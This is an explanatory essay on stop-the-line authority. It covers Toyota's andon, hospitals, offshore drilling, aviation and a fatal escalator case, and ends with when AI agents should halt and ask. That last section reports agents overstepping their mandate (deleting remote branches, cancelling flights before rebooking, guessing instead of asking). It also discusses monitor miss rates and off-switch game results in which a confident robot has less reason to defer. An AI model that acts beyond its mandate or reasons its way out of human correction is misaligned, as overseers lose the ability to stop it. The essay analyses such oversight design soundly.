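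One of the reviews came from Hino, a truck maker that became a Toyota subsidiary in 2001. In 2019, a logistics worker at its West Virginia plant wrote that team leaders were usually covering a station themselves and were "not really available to lead their team". Hino had its own managers, and one review is weak evidence about them, but the review describes the arrangement that Takehiko Harada warned against.

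Graban also saw a plant improve. In the mid-1990s he was a young engineer at GM's engine plant in Livonia, Michigan, where a worker said management wouldn't let him stop the line for quality checks. A new manager who had studied Toyota's methods at NUMMI then told 800 employees that the era of blaming workers was over. Within a few years the plant rose from the very bottom to the top quarter. Graban worries that such improvements tend to fade once the manager behind them leaves.

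### Lights that help managers find slack

Most of this evidence comes from people who regard frequent pulls as a sign of trust. Mike Parker and Jane Slaughter, labour writers who interviewed workers at NUMMI and Mazda, called the system "management by stress" and saw frequent pulls as a sign that managers were pushing people to their limits.

According to Parker and Slaughter, managers in a traditional American plant wanted every light on the andon board to be green, and kept enough spare parts and workers to keep it that way. Under management by stress, an all-green board means the line is too slow or has too many people. Managers speed it up or remove workers until some lights turn yellow and a few turn red. They then fix the stations that cannot cope and start again. Slaughter adds that they can take resources from any station that is always green. The ideal is for every station to keep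 switching between green and yellow, so each pull helps managers find the most work a person can manage.

Parker and Slaughter support this with an example from Yasuhiro Monden, whose book on Toyota's production system was a standard guide for NUMMI's managers. In each minute, five members of a team are busy for the full minute and a sixth has 45 seconds to spare. If the six shared the spare time equally, each could rest for seven and a half seconds. Monden advises against this because it would hide the slack again. He wants the team to keep looking for improvements until it no longer needs the sixth worker.

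In their view, the cord also replaced a stronger protection. At a traditional unionised plant, the company could not arbitrarily change work standards once set, and the union could strike over them even during a contract. At NUMMI, a group leader could easily change a job, and a worker who objected could appeal to a committee with two members from each side. Workers who could not keep up were supposed to pull the cord.

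Parker and Slaughter accept that the cord helps everyone while a new line is starting up and still has many problems. Once the line reaches full speed, they argue, managers assume that anyone who falls behind is at fault. A worker who then pulls the cord is likely to face an unhappy group leader. Working past the end of the station can disrupt the next person's job, and keeping the team leader busy deprives colleagues of help. If the worker lets an unfinished job go, someone further along will pull the cord and get a short rest, and the blame will come back to the worker who fell behind.

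Slaughter reports that trainers at GM's plant in Van Nuys, California, repeatedly told workers that they could and should stop the line if they had a problem. Some team leaders did so when managers ignored their requests for more people. The plant manager then wrote to employees that too many stops were putting production behind schedule, and teams spent much of their meetings discussing when it was acceptable to stop. The workers had used the cord to report a labour shortage, and managers were unwilling to accept that as a reason for stopping.

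Adler confirms part of the critics' case. GM's engineers at Fremont had designed jobs to keep an experienced worker busy for about 45 seconds in every minute, while the norm at NUMMI was about 57 seconds. Everyone agreed that they worked harder than before. Yet none of the people he interviewed wanted to return to the old plant, including those who criticised NUMMI. With few exceptions, these critics objected to how managers applied the system rather than the system itself. Ted Holman, a team leader, said he went home less tired than he had under GM, where workers rushed to build up a stock of parts so that they could take a break. In the company's own surveys, the share of people satisfied with their work rose from around 80% to over 90% by 1991.

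Wilms and colleagues heard much the same at NUMMI, where five of them worked on the line for four months from October 1989. Most of the people they interviewed said they would not go back to GM even if it reopened across the street. Most of the team's funding came from Californian public bodies, with additional support from the car workers' union and several companies, according to *Cultural Transformation at NUMMI*.

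These findings are strong evidence against the claim that NUMMI's workers were worse off than before, but weaker evidence on whether the pace was reasonable. GM's Fremont plant set a very low standard of comparison, and Adler's list of interviewees has only 16 names, several of them managers. NUMMI had also not yet faced heavy demand. Poor sales allowed it to slow the line from one car every 54 seconds to one every 78 seconds during 1987, and in 1988 it used less than 60% of its capacity. Adler acknowledges that there was no evidence of how the plant would behave under a more demanding schedule, which Silva said would be the real test of the company's promises.

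The two sides are partly describing different uses of the same lights. A yellow light can tell a manager that a worker needs help, and a board full of green ones that a team has time to spare. How managers respond to spare time affects whether they keep learning when workers need help. If managers remove a worker from a station that never calls for help, the people left there have a reason to pull the cord when nothing is wrong. They may also hide their spare time. Romero told Adler that he saw no reason to report any when managers would only fill it with more work, which NUMMI's promise of no layoffs did not prevent.

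Workers can also pull the cord together to put pressure on management. Parker and Slaughter point out that a line with few spare parts and no spare workers is easy to disrupt, and they imagine an organised campaign in which everyone presses the stop button because the line is too fast. *The Dialectics of Class Conflict in the Auto Industry* (2017) develops this idea, accepting that flexible production exploits workers but arguing that the features that make it exploitative are also the key to successful resistance. A sudden rise in pulls may therefore be a protest about the workload, which a team leader will not resolve by arriving within seconds to tighten a bolt.

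## Stop authority in hospitals, online retail, offshore drilling and aviation

On a car line, a worker repeats one job every minute and a team leader is a few steps away. Nurses, drillers and pilots do less regular work, often with nobody nearby who is free to help, and stopping can delay them by far more than a minute. Hospitals, companies and regulators have still given them the authority to stop work. In some places people call for help hundreds of times a month, while in others they rarely stop even when a rule requires it.

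### Patient safety alerts at Virginia Mason

Virginia Mason Medical Center, a hospital in Seattle, modelled its patient safety alerts directly on the andon. In 2002 its executives spent two weeks in Japan studying Toyota. Cathie Furman, a nurse who became the hospital's head of quality, saw people come to help when an assembly worker stopped the line. She thought that in a hospital they would have come to yell. Virginia Mason Institute's *Safety Crusade*, a chapter from Charles Kenney's 2011 book about the hospital, explains her view by citing a 2002 survey in which most employees expected punishment or dismissal if they reported their own mistakes. The error reports that people did file typically sat on a shelf for months.

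Anyone on the staff can call an alert about something that has harmed a patient or could do so. As at Toyota, calling is a duty. *Alert system helps stop error before it harms* describes staff as required, not just encouraged, to report. A senior executive answers the alert, makes sure that patients are safe, and starts work on the cause. The executive can also stop a procedure or take someone off duty. Gary Kaplan, the chief executive, asked everyone on his executive committee to promise to drop what they were doing when an alert came in.

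Toyota chooses a responder who can arrive within a minute, whereas Virginia Mason chose one with enough rank to show that it was serious. Rank also helped because the person who notices a fault in a hospital often has less power than the person responsible for it, a problem that is less acute on an assembly line.

A doctor told one nurse to start a patient's chemotherapy even though the patient had not had two tests that the protocol required. In Kenney's account, the nurse telephoned the chief of cancer services, who told the doctor that she was right. The doctor then rang her and verbally abused her. She reported that too, the chief called an alert, and the hospital took the doctor off duty while it investigated. Virginia Mason Institute's *Patient Safety Survey Participation Sharply Increases* appears to describe the same case, but in its version the nurse called two alerts herself. If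 Kenney is right, the nurse did not use the new system, and the case is better evidence for the value of a senior ally than for the alert. Either way, her colleagues saw the hospital thank her and act against the doctor.

Other staff had reasons to stay silent. Some told Sarah Patterson, another of the hospital's leaders, that they had reported problems before and nothing had happened. They also said colleagues would shun them and reporting took too much time. Nurses feared doctors' anger, and doctors feared betraying one another.

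The hospital's own rules were another obstacle. At first, an event counted as an alert only if it was significant, meaning that it involved actual harm or a near miss. Doctors objected that some infections were unavoidable, and the person reporting an event often disagreed with the executive about its importance. Furman ruled on these disputes and took the ones she was unsure of to Kaplan. She later said that people spent so long deciding whether something was an alert that they neglected to fix the problem.

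In February 2005 the hospital stopped requiring that an event be significant and began treating every event involving a patient's safety or well-being as an alert, colour-coded by severity. About 1% of alerts are red, which covers threats to life and other serious harm. Another 8% are orange, which are less severe but often involve several departments. The rest are yellow and can be as minor as an out-of-date tuna sandwich. Callers who are unsure whether a problem is serious can now report it without first having to show that it is.

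The change came three months after a death that an earlier report might have prevented. In November 2004 Mary McClinton, a 69-year-old patient, died after staff mistakenly gave her an antiseptic during a procedure. The radiologist called an alert when she woke in pain, but the harm was already done. *Hospitals Taking Safety Cues From Manufacturers* (Smerd, 2007) quotes a memo on her death in which the hospital admitted that many people had known of the hazard and of a simple way to prevent it. None of them had got the process changed, although staff had been able to call alerts for about two years. A hazard that had not yet hurt anyone would have been hard to present as a significant event, but the memo does not give that as the reason.

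People also fail to stop when they don't notice anything wrong. In 2003 Daniel Hanson, a doctor at the hospital, wrote a prescription for 25 milligrams of a heart drug, and the pharmacist read it as 75. The patient, who was already very ill, died soon after taking the larger dose. Investigators concluded that the ward clerk, the pharmacist and the nurse should each have stopped, because Hanson had used an abbreviation for "daily" that a national hospital accreditor had warned against. When he showed the prescription to a room of doctors, about half read 25 and the rest read 75. Someone who confidently read 75 would have seen no reason to question the dose. The abbreviation was the only clear sign of a problem, and it would have made staff stop only if they treated it as a fault every time they saw it.

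### What the hospital's numbers can support

Virginia Mason received its 50,000th alert in September 2014, an average of roughly 350 a month since 2002. By the end of 2014 the average was 879, apparently per month, and the hospital was aiming for 1,000. Staff were calling more often, but some of the growth came from a change in 2005, when the hospital began counting minor incidents as alerts instead of recording them in separate reports.

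The hospital had about 5,000 employees, so 879 alerts a month is about one per person every six months, whereas Flinchbaugh's estimates for Toyota imply five pulls per worker per shift. Most alerts also don't interrupt any work. One employee called an alert about loose tape on a stair and found it repaired the next day. If Kenney's proportions still applied in 2014, only about nine of the 879 alerts were red. The total is therefore a better measure of the staff's willingness to report problems than of how often they stopped dangerous work.

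The Virginia Mason Institute also reports that professional liability claims fell by 74% between May 2005 and May 2015, although elsewhere it presents the saving as lower insurance premiums. No evidence separates the effect of the alerts from that of the hospital's other changes. During the same years the hospital standardised hundreds of processes and redesigned hoses and tubes so that staff could not put the wrong medicine through them. It had also replaced handwritten prescriptions with computerised ones. The institute offers no comparison with other hospitals, where claims may have fallen too. Claims may also have been unusually high at the start of the period, six months after McClinton's death.

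These weaknesses are common in the field. *A critical review of the research literature on Six Sigma, Lean*, published in 2009, examined studies of hospitals that had adopted Toyota's methods. Most lacked sound statistical analysis or did not account for other causes. They also had no comparison group, so they could not rule out that outside events had affected the results.

The hospital's safety culture survey is more relevant, because it includes a question on whether staff speak up freely when they see something that may harm a patient. In 2013, 80% of answers were positive. The institute gives no earlier result for that question, and an early one would be hard to interpret because only 16% of staff took part in 2004, compared with 88% in 2013. Virginia Mason has good evidence that its staff came to report far more problems, but much weaker evidence of how many patients this saved.

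### Amazon's product withdrawals

Amazon gave its customer-service staff a power closer to a real stop. Marc Onetto, who ran the company's worldwide operations until 2013, described it in *McKinsey Quarterly* in 2014. When a customer calls about a faulty product and other buyers have reported the same fault, the employee who takes the call can remove the product from the website without anyone's approval. It stays off sale until the team responsible has dealt with the cause. Previously, staff could refund each caller but could not prevent the next sale.

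Withdrawing a product costs less than stopping an assembly line, because Amazon loses sales of only that product and can quickly restore the page if the complaint is mistaken. The person who withdraws it can also point to a record of complaints, so a product manager who objects has to dispute the customers' evidence.

Onetto credited the practice with removing tens of thousands of defects a year. He also wrote that 98% of withdrawals uncovered a real underlying problem, which he took as proof that Amazon was right to trust its staff. The figure may also mean that staff acted too late. When a halt causes so little disruption, staff who are almost never wrong are probably leaving some real faults until the evidence is overwhelming. A rule that depends on repeated complaints makes this likely, because several customers have to receive a faulty product before anyone can act. Onetto was describing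 a programme he had overseen, and his figures exclude faulty products that nobody withdrew.

### Stop-work authority offshore

Since 2013, US regulations have given everyone working on an offshore oil or gas facility in federal waters stop-work authority, the right to stop, without punishment, any job they believe is unsafe. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes something similar for the technical staff of a government AI project.

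Under the offshore rule, 30 CFR 250.1930, any worker may stop a job or refuse to do it when there is an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. Whoever receives an order to stop must obey immediately, and the person in charge of the job must bring it to a safe and orderly stop. Work can resume only when the person with ultimate authority on the facility decides that the danger has passed, and someone must record that decision in writing. Companies must explain the procedure to new arrivals and review it at safety meetings.

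On paper, this authority is stronger than the andon, because no supervisor can cancel the stop within seconds. But it is much harder to use, because it covers only imminent danger. A driller who sees an odd reading must first decide that it could kill someone and then stop the job outright. The rule has no equivalent of the andon's yellow light. Virginia Mason had a similar difficulty when it accepted reports only of significant events.

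Workers on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon had stop-work authority under company policy before the federal rule existed. On 20 April 2010 they were testing whether the cement at the bottom of a well in the Gulf of Mexico was holding back the oil and gas. After they released the pressure inside the drill pipe, it should have stayed at zero, but it climbed to about 1,400 pounds per square inch. The crew accepted an explanation that made the reading seem harmless, repeated the test on a different pipe, and carried on when the second pipe showed no pressure. The well blew out that evening, killing eleven people. Federal investigators later listed the failure to stop work after repeated warnings as a contributing cause.

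The crew had a clear standard, a reading that violated it, and permission to stop. But stopping was expensive because the rig alone cost BP about half a million dollars a day, and the well was weeks behind schedule. Several companies' employees worked side by side, so a worker who stopped the job could cost a client money as well as their own employer. A ban on reprisals is hard to enforce when a client can retaliate by not hiring a contractor again.

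"We can stop work, but then nothing gets done", a 2018 article in *Safety Science* by David Weber and colleagues, examines what helps and hinders workers in using stop-work authority. As the title suggests, stopping a job holds up the work, and giving workers permission to stop doesn't change that. The federal rule requires procedures and training, but a company can provide both at a facility where nobody has ever stopped a job.

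### Go-arounds

Pilots have clearer instructions than drillers about when to stop. A landing aircraft has to be on the right path and at the right speed, with its wheels and flaps in position, by a set height, often 1,000 feet. If it isn't, the approach is unstable and airline rules require the pilots to go around, which means adding power, climbing away and trying again.

Pilots seldom abandon a landing when their approach is unstable. The Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit that studies aviation accidents, reported in 2017 that only about 3% of unstable approaches end in a go-around. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of the power to interrupt dangerous activities, cites the figure as an example of a stop that is available, mandatory and unused.

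Pilots who continue an unstable approach are aboard the aircraft, so they bear the consequences themselves, unlike an assembly worker who lets a defect pass. But nearly all unstable approaches end in an ordinary landing, so a pilot who continues usually comes to see the rule as too cautious. The foundation found that many pilots considered the criteria unrealistic and that managers did little about violations.

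A go-around uses fuel, delays passengers and requires a busy manoeuvre close to the ground. About one in ten of the go-around reports the foundation examined described a potentially hazardous outcome, so some of the pilots in the other 97% may have been right that landing was safer. However, a fixed limit is meant to spare tired people a difficult judgement in the last minute of a flight, and pilots who treat the limit as advice are still making that judgement.

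When the foundation did its research, many airlines had already promised not to punish pilots for going around, but most pilots still landed. The promise removes one deterrent, and the go-around rate might be even lower without it. However, a no-blame policy mainly protects pilots who have decided to go around. It has little effect on those who believe that nothing is wrong, or who have watched colleagues land from the same position for years without anyone mentioning it afterwards. According to Perez, the industry has responded with automated warnings that pilots find hard to ignore. These shift part of the job of noticing problems from pilots to machines, as Toyota does with its sensors.

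### The escalator at Davis station

Using an escalator's stop button requires far less judgement than any of these. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston. The steps caught his shirt, which tightened around his throat. Surveillance video shows riders passing him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* reports that about 12 people passed him and that the first emergency call came roughly 18 minutes after he fell. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

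The riders faced almost none of the obstacles that the workers faced in the other cases. No supervisor was watching them, and no production depended on the escalator. They also did not need permission. A spokesperson for the transit authority later said that any member of the public can press the button in an emergency, according to Elevator World's *MBTA Escalators Incident Resulting in Mans Death Sees Second Mishap* (2026). An abrupt stop can throw other riders off balance, but the escalator was unlikely to be crowded at that hour.

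Two riders tried to pull McCluskey free before moving on, so unwillingness to help does not explain why they didn't press the button. They may not have known about it, or may not have thought of it while looking at a man on the floor. Others may not have realised that he was in danger. Virginia Mason's staff know whom to call and that someone will answer, but at Davis nobody had the job of acting, and each rider could assume that another would.

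Making the button easier to notice helps, but it also makes misuse more likely. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its escalator buttons because it feared pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. Boston's buttons were already marked when McCluskey fell, and after his death the city's transit authority ran a campaign to remind people to use them.

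Riders used the buttons in two similar accidents that summer. In June, passers-by stopped an escalator that had caught someone's clothing, and rescuers freed the person unhurt, according to the City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026). On 31 July, the same Davis escalator caught a woman's clothes. Someone pressed the button within about two minutes, and she escaped with a hand injury. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that the person just ahead of her pressed it.

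The campaign may have made the difference, but two rescues are too few to prove it. News of McCluskey's death had probably taught many riders about the button anyway, and the woman's rescuer was close by when she fell. A passenger had also found and pressed the button without a campaign in 2021, when an escalator at Boston's Back Bay station suddenly ran backwards and hurt nine people, as CBS News' *MBTA Says Inspectors Checked Escalator 3 Weeks Before It Malfunctioned* reported. That emergency was obvious because people were screaming and falling over one another, whereas a man lying still at the bottom of an escalator before dawn is easier to misread.

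A Toyota worker who pulls the cord several times a shift knows from experience what it is for and who will come. Most escalator riders have never pressed the stop button, so they would be using it for the first time in an emergency, among strangers. A visible button and permission to press it are enough for some riders. When a stop is rarely needed, it is safer to make someone responsible for it and have that person practise beforehand.

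## Deciding when an AI agent should halt and ask

An assembly worker can tell that something is wrong because the job has a standard sequence and a set time. AI agents often have much less to compare their work against. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told the company's programming agent to "clean up old branches", meaning disused copies of a program's code. The agent listed the copies on a remote server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. The user may have wanted to delete only the copies on their own computer. The agent had no standard for where the job ended, so it had no reason to treat the deletion as abnormal.

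### What an agent can check its work against

An agent's closest equivalent to a job standard is a written mandate, which sets out what it may do, which files and accounts it may touch, and which actions need permission. Anthropic has a separate program check Claude Code's riskier actions, and that program treats anything the agent has chosen for itself as unauthorised until the user agrees to it, so a request to tidy up does not cover a mass deletion. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to somebody else. If the mandate had given the job's number, the agent would not have had to guess which job the user meant.

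The agent also needs an expected result for each step. If it has to move 200 invoices to an empty folder, the folder should contain 200 files afterwards. A count of 187 is abnormal even if no command returned an error. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes a design for controlling agents that includes a check after each action, comparing the situation before and after. Such a check can prevent the next action but not the one just completed, so an irreversible step needs a check beforehand.

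Limits on money, time and repeated attempts serve the same purpose for an AI agent as cycle time does on an assembly line. An agent that has spent three hours on a 20-minute task is probably stuck, even if it reports that it is making progress.

A trigger is a condition that causes a halt, such as a wrong file count or an overrun. Perez treats the choice of triggers as both a legal and a technical question, because someone has to decide what evidence justifies a stop. He points out that the EU's AI Act requires a stop button or something similar for high-risk systems but doesn't specify in detail when people may use it.

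### Triggers that software can check

The most dependable triggers rely on facts that ordinary software can check. In Besanson's main example, an agent buys supplies for a company. Before the agent places an order, software checks the amount and sends any order of €50,000 or more to a purchasing manager, regardless of the agent's own opinion of the order. If the manager doesn't answer within 600 seconds, the system rejects the order.

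Besanson considers the agent's prompt the weakest place for such a rule, because the agent may not follow it. A rule built into the purchasing software is stronger, and a control outside the agent's own program, such as a restriction on its account, is the strongest.

A fixed trigger catches only the cases its author foresaw. An agent that places two orders of €30,000 never sets off this trigger, so the company also needs a limit on the running total. Besanson tested the design on a simulated purchasing task, and no forbidden order got through as long as the rules were exact. The test shows that the mechanism can work, but a real company could still write the wrong rules.

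Besanson advises against using a second language model as the check, because it slows down every step and may be as unpredictable as the agent. However, many parts of a mandate cannot be expressed as an amount. Someone or something has to decide whether "clean up old branches" permits deleting shared work. Anthropic therefore built its check from a language model. The model receives what the user wrote and the agent's proposed action, but none of the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve something. When Anthropic's engineers also gave the model the agent's messages and the results of its commands, it became worse at catching actions that went too far.

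The check has two stages. In Anthropic's tests, a quick first stage mistakenly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second stage, which rechecked only the flagged actions, cut the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. The dangerous actions came from only 52 real cases, so the true miss rate could be well above or below 17%. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. Defining more precisely what the agent is authorised to do would therefore probably prevent more of these misses than improving its ability to detect danger.

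After most blocks, the agent receives a refusal and looks for a safer way to continue. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, it stops and a person takes over the decisions. This trigger is crude, but repeated refusals are a good sign that an agent is stuck or is trying to do something the user would not want.

### When a halt is worth its cost

Where no fixed trigger applies, somebody has to decide how much suspicion justifies a halt. The factory rule, *p* × *F* > *H*, assumed that a halt always prevents the damage. The rule for an agent needs another term because a responder may miss the error. Let *p* be the probability that the agent's next action is an error, *L* the loss if the error goes ahead, *C* the cost of a halt, and *d* the chance that a halt catches the error.

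If the agent carries on, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. If it halts, the company pays *C* and still suffers the errors that the responder misses, so the expected cost is *C* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. Halting is cheaper when

*d* × *p* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose an error would cost $2,000 and a halt catches nine errors in ten. If a halt costs $90, the agent should halt whenever the chance of an error is above 5%. At $9 per halt, the threshold falls to 0.5%.

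The threshold also depends on *L*, which is small for an action that someone can easily reverse. Anthropic used Claude to classify the actions agents took through its public API and estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible. An agent that halted before each of those would stop about once in 125 actions. Nearly half of the actions were software engineering, so an agent that sends emails or payments would need to stop more often.

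### Asking someone who may be wrong

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines the same decision from the agent's side, asking why an agent would let a person stop it. In the game, a robot aims to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

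Suppose an agent is considering an action worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the agent asks a well-informed person, they will allow the action if it is good and prevent it if it is bad, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average, which is 4 more than the agent can get without asking.

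The original game has no penalty for asking. If halting to ask does carry a penalty, the robot should ask as long as the penalty is below 4. The threshold rule gives the same answer, because a 40% chance of losing 10 is an expected loss of 4, and asking is certain to catch the error. A more confident robot gains less from asking. If the action is good with probability 0.95, asking adds only 0.5.

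Asking also gains less when the person makes mistakes. Suppose they judge correctly nine times in ten, whether the action is good or bad. Asking is then worth 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 4 = 5, and the gain over acting alone falls from 4 to 3. If they are right 80% of the time the gain is 2, and at 60% it disappears. Part of the loss comes from good actions that the person refuses, which the threshold rule leaves out. If *f* is the chance that a responder refuses a sound action and *G* is what that action would have been worth, halting pays when

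*d* × *p* × *L* − *f* × (1 − *p*) × *G* > *C*.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not let the toddler it is taking to preschool switch it off. In their model, a robot that is certain of what a person wants will defer to that person only if the person never makes mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of human error and any beliefs the robot might hold. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reworks the game and again concludes that a robot has less reason to defer when it is very sure of the person's wishes and thinks the person is irrational.

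Ignoring a toddler may be sensible, but the same reasoning is dangerous in an agent that overestimates its own judgement, because it would see no value in asking in the very cases where a person could correct it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will achieve little. A designer can let an agent calculate whether an optional question is worth asking, but should not let it use that calculation to override a fixed trigger or an operator stop.

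People who approve agents' actions can miss most of the dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a programming agent that asked for permission to act. Partway through, one request showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers caught only six of the 116 that it missed.

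These detection rates change the threshold a great deal. For an error that would cost $2,000:

| Chance that a halt catches the error | Threshold if a halt costs $90 | Threshold if a halt costs $9 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 9% | 0.9% |
| 13.6% | 33% | 3.3% |
| 5% | 90% | 9% |

In the bottom row, a halt that costs $90 is worthwhile only if the agent is at least 90% sure it is about to make a mistake, and in that case it should drop the action without asking anyone.

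The experiment probably understates how well people would answer rare, well-explained halts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose, and most of the requests they saw were routine. Anthropic also used the results to justify making its own check the default. In ordinary use, Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests to run a command or take a similar step, but they reject 39% of the agent's plans. Some of those rejections must reflect taste, but the difference suggests that people read plans more carefully than repeated requests to run commands.

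Asking too often can also lead people to turn the questions off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses all permission requests.

### How well agents judge their own doubt

The agent has to estimate *p* itself unless a fixed trigger applies. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) asked eight language models to predict recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender had approved a loan. Each model then chose between acting on its prediction and passing the case to a person. The paper's rule is the threshold rule with a responder who never errs. A model should ask when its confidence is below 1 minus the ratio of the cost of asking to the cost of an error. If an error costs four times as much as a question, the model should ask whenever it is less than 75% confident.

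The researchers told the models how accurate a simple prediction would be in each case, but the models used this information differently. Some were as likely to act as to ask when the accuracy was only about 55%, while others asked more than half the time when it was above 90%. Neither a model's size nor its design predicted how it would use the information. The models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of comparisons. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini appeared well calibrated, meaning its confidence matched how often it was right, but only because large errors in opposite directions cancelled out. It underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 percentage points on loans and overestimated it by up to 27 on abusive comments.

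Models made better decisions when they were given the costs and could reason about them. Under those conditions, GPT-5-mini's share of correct decisions to act or ask rose from 65% to 87%. A smaller model trained on worked examples made almost no mistakes, even on a type of task it had not trained on, but its prompt included the probability of success. When the researchers removed that probability, the model made up its own estimates and was right only about 84% of the time. Language models can therefore learn to apply the threshold, but they still need a reliable estimate of *p*.

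*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) proposes that an agent keep updating this estimate as it works and hand the task to a stronger model when the expected benefit is large enough. The method worked as predicted in simulations but failed when the agent's confidence was badly calibrated. The paper leaves open whether current models' signals of uncertainty are accurate enough for the method to work in practice.

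Agents that use tools have a harder problem, because they may discover a reason to stop only after they have started changing things. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, so that the agent should complete one and refuse or ask about the other. An agent has to get both right to score, so one that always acts or always asks scores zero, and one that chooses at random gets at most 25%. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 of the 17 scored below 50%. Models that were better at completing tasks were not much better at recognising when to hold back.

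Some of the agents declined only after doing damage. When told to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one, they cancelled the flight, found no suitable seat, and reported that they could not rebook. A fixed trigger could have prevented this by blocking any cancellation until the agent had found a replacement.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested whether agents notice that they lack information. They took 300 programming and database tasks and removed or obscured several essential facts in each. An agent could question a simulated colleague, who supplied a fact only when asked about it. Given all the facts at the start, four leading models solved 75 to 89% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to decide what to ask, they solved 4 to 24%. OpenAI's models seldom asked and filled the gaps with guesses. Anthropic's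 Claude Opus 4.6 asked more on the programming tasks, but only about a quarter of its questions there were relevant.

In this test, an agent failed if it missed a single gap, so the results overstate how often agents fail in ordinary work. The results also come from models released by early 2026, and training seems to help agents find and ask about gaps. When Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for asking relevant questions and finding more of the gaps, it improved at both and solved more tasks, including tasks of a kind it had not trained on.

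In everyday use, people catch some of the problems that agents miss. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, new users interrupted about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%, where a turn is the period from when the agent starts work until it stops. Experienced users also let the agent run without approving each action in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary, though it acknowledges that experienced users may also be attempting harder tasks.

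Among Anthropic's employees, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. On its own, the drop in interventions would be as ambiguous as the falling number of cord pulls at NUMMI, because people might have stopped paying attention.

An agent's own doubt is therefore most useful in addition to fixed triggers. It is too unreliable to be the only protection against a loss the company cannot afford.

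### How many halts a responder can answer

Lowering the threshold produces more halts, each of which takes a responder's time. A responder who averages four minutes per halt can answer at most 15 an hour. Even at 14 an hour, agents may have to wait, because several halts may arrive together and some take much longer than others.

The standard model of this situation is the M/M/1 queue, which has one responder, random arrivals and random handling times. If λ halts arrive per hour and the responder can handle μ per hour, the average wait before the responder starts on a halt is

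λ / (μ × (μ − λ)) hours.

With μ = 15, the formula gives:

| Halts per hour | Share of time the responder is busy | Average wait | Average number of agents waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 2 minutes | 0.2 |
| 10 | 67% | 8 minutes | 1.3 |
| 13 | 87% | 26 minutes | 5.6 |
| 14 | 93% | 56 minutes | 13 |

The queue keeps growing if there are 15 or more halts an hour in total. If each agent halts once every two hours, one responder can look after 20 agents with an average wait of 8 minutes, but with 28 agents the average wait is nearly an hour.

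An increase from 13 to 14 halts an hour adds more than seven agents to the average queue. Most of the extra waiting falls on other agents, so an agent that considers only its own delay will call too often when the responder is busy. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) accounts for this by adding a congestion cost, which rises as more cases wait, to the cost of handling each case.

The cost of a halt, *C*, therefore depends on how many other halts there are. Suppose the responder's time costs $1 a minute and an agent's delay costs 50 cents a minute. At 10 halts an hour, each halt costs $4 for the responder's time and $4 for the wait. At 14 halts an hour, the cost of the wait rises to $28. If a halt has a 90% chance of catching a $2,000 error, the threshold for halting rises from about 0.4% to 1.8%, before counting the delay to other agents.

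Besanson uses the same kind of model to argue that companies have to set triggers and staffing together. If people cannot answer before it is too late to undo an action, their approval offers no protection. An average wait can hide this problem. At 10 halts an hour, the average is 8 minutes, which is within the 600-second limit on purchase orders, but 29% of halts would wait longer than that, so the system would refuse many sound orders before a manager had looked at them.

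A company that makes halts easier to call therefore needs more responders, better triggers or grouped questions. A second responder sharing the same queue would cut the average wait at 14 halts an hour from 56 minutes to about one. Each responder would be idle more than half the time, but Toyota accepts such idle time when it keeps team leaders free.

Better triggers can shorten the wait nearly as much as adding staff. Eliminating four unnecessary halts an hour reduces it from 56 minutes to 8. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automatic rules and reserving people for actions that are irreversible, unfamiliar or likely to have a large effect.

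Keeping handling times similar also shortens the wait. *Queue & AI* (2026) points out that the wait depends on both the average time per task and how much that time varies. If every halt took exactly four minutes, the average waits at 10 and 14 halts an hour would fall by half, to 4 and 28 minutes. A company can get part of this benefit by passing any halt that needs a long investigation to someone else, so that quick questions do not wait behind it.

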